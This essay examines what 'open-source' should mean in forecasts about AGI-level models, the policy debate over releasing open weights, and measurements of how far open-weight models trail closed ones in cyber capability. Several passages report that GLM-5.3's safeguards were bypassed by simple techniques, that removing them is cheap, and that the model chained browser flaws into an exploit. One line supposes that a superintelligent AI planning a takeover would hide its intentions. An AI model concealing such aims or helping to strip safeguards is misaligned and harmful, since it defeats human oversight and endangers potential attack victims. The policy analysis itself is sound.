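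| Months after the first AI | Event | Meaning of "free, open-source" that would stop the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A thief posts the first AI's weights as a torrent | Anyone can get the weights, with or without consent |
| 6 | A second company posts an equal model for six hours under the MIT licence, without data | The developer has offered the weights under an open-source licence |
| 14 | A third company posts an equal model permanently, but large firms need a separate agreement | Ordinary users have a lasting, lawful source |
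| 30 | A non-profit releases an equal model with all its code and data | The model meets the Open Source Initiative's definition |

The longest answer is ten times the shortest, even though everyone agrees about what happened. Two people who forecast six and thirty months might have had identical expectations about AI.

The other terms are also hard to apply. "Free" could mean free of charge or free to modify, and a model that costs nothing to download may cost 80 dollars an hour to run. "Program" doesn't accurately describe weights. A company may keep its first success secret, so outsiders wouldn't know when to start counting the time. "Equally capable" depends on the harness and the computing budget, which the wording doesn't mention.

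Disputes like this have already affected prediction markets. On Manifold, where people bet mostly play money, the market *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a model to be "verifiably open source, with its codebase freely available to the public". Traders asked what the codebase of a language model is, whether Llama counted, and whether a torrent with only the weights would. One trader wondered whether the market was just a bet on how someone would answer those questions. The market resolved "N/A", so neither side won.

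Another market, Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, used a clear but very broad definition. A model would count as open source if people outside the organisation could access the weights, even if hackers had stolen them. The market's creator admitted that this differed from normal usage, but said the question was about misuse and proliferation. Taken literally, the rule would also cover a model shared only with the 10,000 institutions under contract, or with a single outside laboratory. That is a serious flaw in a question about proliferation, because the rule treats a guarded copy the same as one anyone can download.

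Several question writers have done better by asking about downloads. Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* (2024) concerns models "downloadable by the general public", which leaves out licences and training data. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) used "widely available for download" and resolved Yes, although "widely" could have reopened the argument about how many downloads are enough. A question copied from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, keeps the popular term "open-source" but defines it as available for download. It also measures the delay from when a closed model reaches a broad audience, which outsiders can observe. Its text leaves unclear whether a leaked model counts, or one that was available for only six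 hours.

Long definitions can also go wrong. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* reproduces a contract from Polymarket, a real-money betting site. The contract covers models whose "weights and source are publicly downloadable", regardless of licence limits on use. "Source" presumably means the inference code, because the contract lists Llama and DeepSeek as examples and their developers withhold the full training code. The contract also excludes "deprecated" and "preview-only" models. If the government banned the model from the example a week after its six-hour release, traders could disagree about whether the company had deprecated it.

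A forecaster interested in misuse could avoid most of these problems with wording like this:

*How many days will pass between the first public offer, in any form, of an AI system that meets threshold T and the first public download of a model that meets T?*

1. *Threshold T:* the system can do paid tasks that made up at least 65% of US wages in 2026, as judged by a panel named in advance.
2. *Public download:* any member of the public can find and fetch a complete, unencrypted copy of the weights without individual approval, and at least one person outside the developer has done so.
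3. *Consent:* leaks and thefts count if they lead to a public download.
4. *Irrelevant facts:* the licence, the number of further downloads, the release of code or data, and any later removal do not affect the answer.
5. *Testing:* the panel uses the downloaded weights with software and hardware that the public can buy or rent, and spends no more per task than a person would cost.

In the timeline above, this gives three months, provided the stolen weights pass the panel's tests. If the first AI depended on private agent software, the period would last until the public had a working substitute. Someone who wants to know when small businesses will be able to build on such a model could change the second and third conditions to require a page that stays up for at least 90 days and a licence that permits commercial use by small firms. The answer would then be about seventeen months, because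 the third company's page would have to stay up for three months to qualify.

Contracts deserve the same care. Suppose a cloud company pays for exclusive rights to sell access to a model, with payments to end if the developer makes the model "open source". The developer then posts the weights under the MIT licence, without the code or data. Rivals begin selling the same model within days, but the developer can argue that payments are still due, because the model doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The cloud company would be better protected by a clause that ends its payments "when the complete weights become available for public download, with or without the developer's consent".

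## What developers, governments and critics say about releasing such a system

Rules about openness can be as valuable to a company as a contract. American open-weight models already fall outside the government's voluntary tests, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights, which would protect people from liability if they met certain conditions. Those conditions would determine who benefits. A developer with a licence like Kimi K3's could qualify if public download were enough, but almost no leading developer would qualify under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

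Companies that sell hosted access stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

Supporters of open weights have interests too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes a familiar strategy in which a company helps make one product cheap to sell more of another that goes with it. Nvidia sells the accelerators that run AI models, so it gains when anyone can get a capable model for free. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. That seems right about the summer of 2026, but an argument can still be true when the company making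 it stands to profit.

### The case for wide release

More than 230 technology companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24. Kimi K3 had come out eight days earlier, and officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI both signed, although Axios had described OpenAI only days earlier as united with Anthropic against open models. Both companies offer their best models only as hosted services, and the letter does not commit them to publishing those models.

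The signatories compare releasing open weights to the choice open-source programmers made in the 1980s. They argue that a hospital or small company can adapt an existing model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say open weights let customers avoid depending on one supplier, and create competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among model developers.

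They also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. An incident that summer gives this case some support. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended off an attack with the help of open-weight models. Artzi calls the episode a hack by an OpenAI model.

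The signatories admit that developers can't control released weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibiting open weights and warn policymakers against "premature restrictions" on open models. They never discuss whether some models might be too capable to publish. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for an ordinary model because regulators can learn from early mistakes, but for an AGI-level system could mean waiting for evidence that arrives only after thousands of people have the weights.

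Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks open models are easiest to justify as a way to stop power from becoming concentrated and to treat AI as a public good. This argument becomes more important as models improve. If an AGI-level system could do most office work, a company that controlled all access to it could decide which businesses, newspapers or political parties could use it.

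The best reply is that a download distributes the weights but not the computing power. A company with a large data centre could still run far more copies than a person with a rented cluster, so public download would do little to equalise power between them. But customers refused by the developer could go to another host. That is a substantial benefit, though smaller than one would expect from a "public good".

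Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes Seger's concern seriously but is neutral about open weights. He thinks they are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but expects them to be unsustainable in the long term. His argument against banning them now is mostly political. He argues that people resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once one begins, so safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning. A superintelligent AI planning to take over would try to hide its intentions, whereas criminals using open-weight models for hacking would cause visible damage, and governments would respond.

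Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, and even a small AI-assisted attack would probably lead to a ban. He acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack in between. Suppose that attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and that AI passes through the whole range in one year. The chance of getting no warning is then:

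e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%

If attempts averaged two a year, the chance would fall to about 14%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would strengthen his argument. But a warning is useful only if it comes before someone posts the truly dangerous model, because a ban could prevent the next release but couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Some people who want AI development slowed reach a similar conclusion. They see the leading closed models as the more immediate problem, because those models are the most capable and their developers still can't reliably align them. They think open-weight models somewhat behind the frontier might even help, by causing smaller disasters that persuade governments to act. They expect governments to stop open releases before such releases become an existential risk. The argument is reasonable for today's models,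 but it depends on governments recognising when to step in, and it is not a reason to publish an AGI-level system.

### The case for limits tied to capability

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

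His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the worst model might be one it trained in secret for its army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models will be badly aligned. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

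Amodei instead supports three policies:

1. restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and acting against smuggling;
2. deterring large-scale distillation (training on another model's answers);
3. testing all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, whether they are open or closed.

He disputes the signatories' assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

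Alexander finds the statement ambiguous. Amodei praises open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers may not release models that fail the tests, mandatory testing is a ban on those models. Mandatory testing would also affect open and closed developers differently, even if the law treated them alike. After a bad result, the developer of a hosted model could monitor customers and refuse some of them, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to change the model.

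*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that the safeguards Amodei relies on for closed models offer "little to no defense" in open ones, partly because users can remove them by fine-tuning. A useful test of an open-weight model would therefore have to measure what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

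The unequal effect doesn't make the testing proposal unfair, because it comes from a real difference in what developers can do after release. But Anthropic would gain commercially if its rivals' models failed, which is a good reason to have an independent body run the tests and to publish the criteria beforehand. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, because otherwise a Chinese developer could publish a model that an American developer would have to keep private.

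In the 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, compared publishing the weights of an AGI to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He argued that anyone who thinks publishing the sequence is obviously unwise should think again before publishing the weights.

Critics answered that scientists already publish dangerous genomes. The US National Institutes of Health hosts the genome of variola major, the virus that causes smallpox, for anyone to read. One scientist replied that publishing it may have been a mistake, but the example shows that comparing weights to a genome can't settle by intuition alone whether to release them. The comparison also understates how much easier weights are to use, since turning a genome into a virus takes a laboratory and expert work, while weights run as soon as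 someone loads them onto suitable machines. An AGI-level model might even supply some of the expertise that an attacker lacks.

MIRI goes further than Amodei or Bengio and wants an international halt to the development of much more capable AI. Under an effective halt, nobody would have an AGI-level model to publish. Alexander says the few safety groups whose proposals would rule out open-weight models treat this as collateral damage, and he knows of none that has made opposing open weights central to its activism. MIRI's policy would also address the danger from closed models, which a rule about downloads can't do. But it is much harder to achieve, because the United States and China would both have to accept it and verify each other's compliance.

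As a less drastic alternative, Hedlin proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. This could give law-abiding users a better choice, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from choosing a less safe model or fine-tuning the safer one.

### Judging only the added risk

In its July 2024 report, NTIA declined to choose between these positions. It found that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions, or to show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models and other existing technology. In simplified form:

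marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them

If a hosted model and a search engine already give a criminal the same help, publishing another model with that ability changes little. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, develop thresholds and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It wanted the evidence to include how long open-weight models took to match the capabilities of closed ones.

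Assessing each release by its marginal risk has a weakness when many developers release models one after another. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already public, each release has a small marginal risk, but ten of them might add up to a large one. Once somebody had published an AGI-level system, the next developer could point out that its own equally capable model added almost no risk. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year, as well as with the latest model.

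NTIA also recognised that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Its approach therefore works best if somebody tests the leading closed models early and the open-weight ones arrive later.

### How far open-weight models trail in cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute published the most careful estimate of that delay in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

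One part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or analysing an unfamiliar program. A technically trained beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 typically need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

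The other part used simulated computer networks. In the main one, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out.

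The lower end of the four-to-seven-month range comes from the short tasks and the upper end from the simulated networks, where AISI regards its evidence as weaker, so the range is not a margin of error around a single measurement. V4-Pro's result on the network was outside the range. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do. It warns against applying the result to abilities other than cyber ones.

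At the developers' advertised prices, a full network run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 70 runs with V4-Pro for each run with Opus, which might make up for some of the difference in skill.

AISI said its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump made in April by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August, soon supplied some evidence. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's tests of it. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarises the main results:

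| Test | What the model had to do | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Binary Exploitation, 100 tasks | Take full control of the execution of open-source programs | 4% | 6% |

The differences are small enough that chance could easily explain them. On these tests, GLM-5.3 roughly matched a closed model announced less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test. Anthropic treats the rise from zero to four tasks in a hundred as crossing a threshold, although it is weak evidence by itself.

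Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on a more realistic problem. One of them had it work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. He normally recommends running models on one's own machine because nobody can take them away or quietly change them, but he recognises that this also helps attackers.

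Anthropic sells a competing product, so its report deserves some caution. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already assessed GLM-5.3 on September 17 and ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can help defenders.

Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects follows open models, replied on October 6 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out, and that this weakened the case for banning open models, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). This is relevant evidence because the worst predictions implied visible damage, but it is not yet strong evidence. Attackers rarely announce their tools, developers have no logs of models run on private machines, and a careful intrusion can take months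 to discover. Lambert's point would carry much more weight if a year passed without such an attack.

### What a lag of months would mean for an AGI-level system

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic used it that way with Mythos Preview, giving the model to trusted organisations that found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A rough calculation shows how much such a head start is worth:

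time to spare = lag − wait for access − time needed to prepare

Suppose defenders wait one month for access to a new closed model and then need four months to fix the flaws they find with it. They finish two months early if a comparable downloadable model comes out seven months after the closed one, but a month late if it comes out after four. If the defence is a vaccine that takes years to develop, either lag is far too short.

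If minimal AGI arrived as a hosted model at the end of 2027, a date based on Shane Legg's forecast, the same lag would bring a downloadable equivalent between about the end of April and the end of July 2028. This extrapolates from two models' performance at hacking, so the dates could be badly wrong. A developer might also use its system privately for months before offering it to customers, so it would have more time than the public before a downloadable equivalent appeared.

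The difference in ability may also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months. A model six months behind can then complete tasks half as long as the leading model can. If AI-run research shortened the doubling time to two months, the same lag would span three doublings, and the leading model could complete tasks eight times as long. That would support Alexander's hope that aligned closed models could protect people from dangerous open ones. But the downloadable model would be just as capable of harming a hospital that had no access to the leading model or hadn't installed its fixes.

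In 2024, Withers suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag, because fewer developers could afford to train comparable models or could learn how others had done it. AISI's later measurements suggest that the lag has shortened instead, at least in cyber. Amodei attributes part of this to distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, so stopping it should lengthen the lag. Keeping the strongest closed models private would have a similar effect, because outsiders couldn't query them to collect the outputs that distillation requires.

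On July 28, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, Willison reports. If American companies slowed or paused and the developers of open-weight models didn't, the lag between their models could shorten, and defenders would lose some of their head start.

The Chinese government may be the most important influence, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In early July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster interprets this as a sign that China wants both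 and hasn't decided how to balance them.

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see a three-tier system emerging. Developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. An AGI-level system would almost certainly belong in the most sensitive tier. A downloadable Chinese AGI could then be delayed indefinitely, even if the lag for ordinary models remained a few months.

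On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. A Chinese company could therefore sell hosted access abroad, but it might need permission to publish its weights if officials counted posting them on a public page as overseas deployment. By contrast, an American company can remove its weights from export control by publishing them.

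Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models, while Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as part of the ministry's routine trade management, aimed at no particular country. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models but isn't doing so now. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month, which fits that reading. Even a strict Chinese rule wouldn't guarantee a longer lag, because a developer elsewhere could publish a comparable model or a thief could leak one.

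### How developers' promises changed

OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world, and Alexander objected at the time. He explains in a footnote to his 2026 essay that he and others then expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier lab. Today, people who download a model can use it but usually can't build a better one. An AGI-level system could revive the old concern, because it might be able to do AI research for anyone with enough chips.

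In January 2016, after someone sent Elon Musk a link to Alexander's original essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed it in an email to Musk and other founders, writing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Under this definition, a company could call itself open without letting anyone download a model.

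Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned a founding agreement to develop AGI for the public and keep it open. He asked the court to make OpenAI share its technology and to find that GPT-4 was an AGI. A few days later, OpenAI published its 2016 emails with Musk. They are good evidence that he accepted less openness at the time, but his short private reply doesn't show what donors or the public had been led to expect. Musk withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. The new case centred on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by pursuing profit, which a court can decide without defining "open".

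In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It continued to offer its most capable models only as hosted services.

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company aimed to build general intelligence, open-source it responsibly and make it widely available. The word "responsibly" left room to change course, and in an interview that April he said Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if their abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

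In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. Four months later it released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0. Zuckerberg had never promised to publish every model, but people who remembered only the 2024 headline could reasonably have expected Meta to make its best model downloadable. Safety and the commercial value of a model that competitors can't copy may each help explain the change.

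DeepSeek's position has changed least. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that the company was pursuing AGI and would not become closed. He thought secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage and that building a strong technical community mattered more. DeepSeek has continued to publish capable models, including V4.1-Flash. But Liang spoke before Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access. If they adopt the three tiers that Cheung and Wang describe, DeepSeek may not be allowed to publish an AGI-level system, even if it still wants to.
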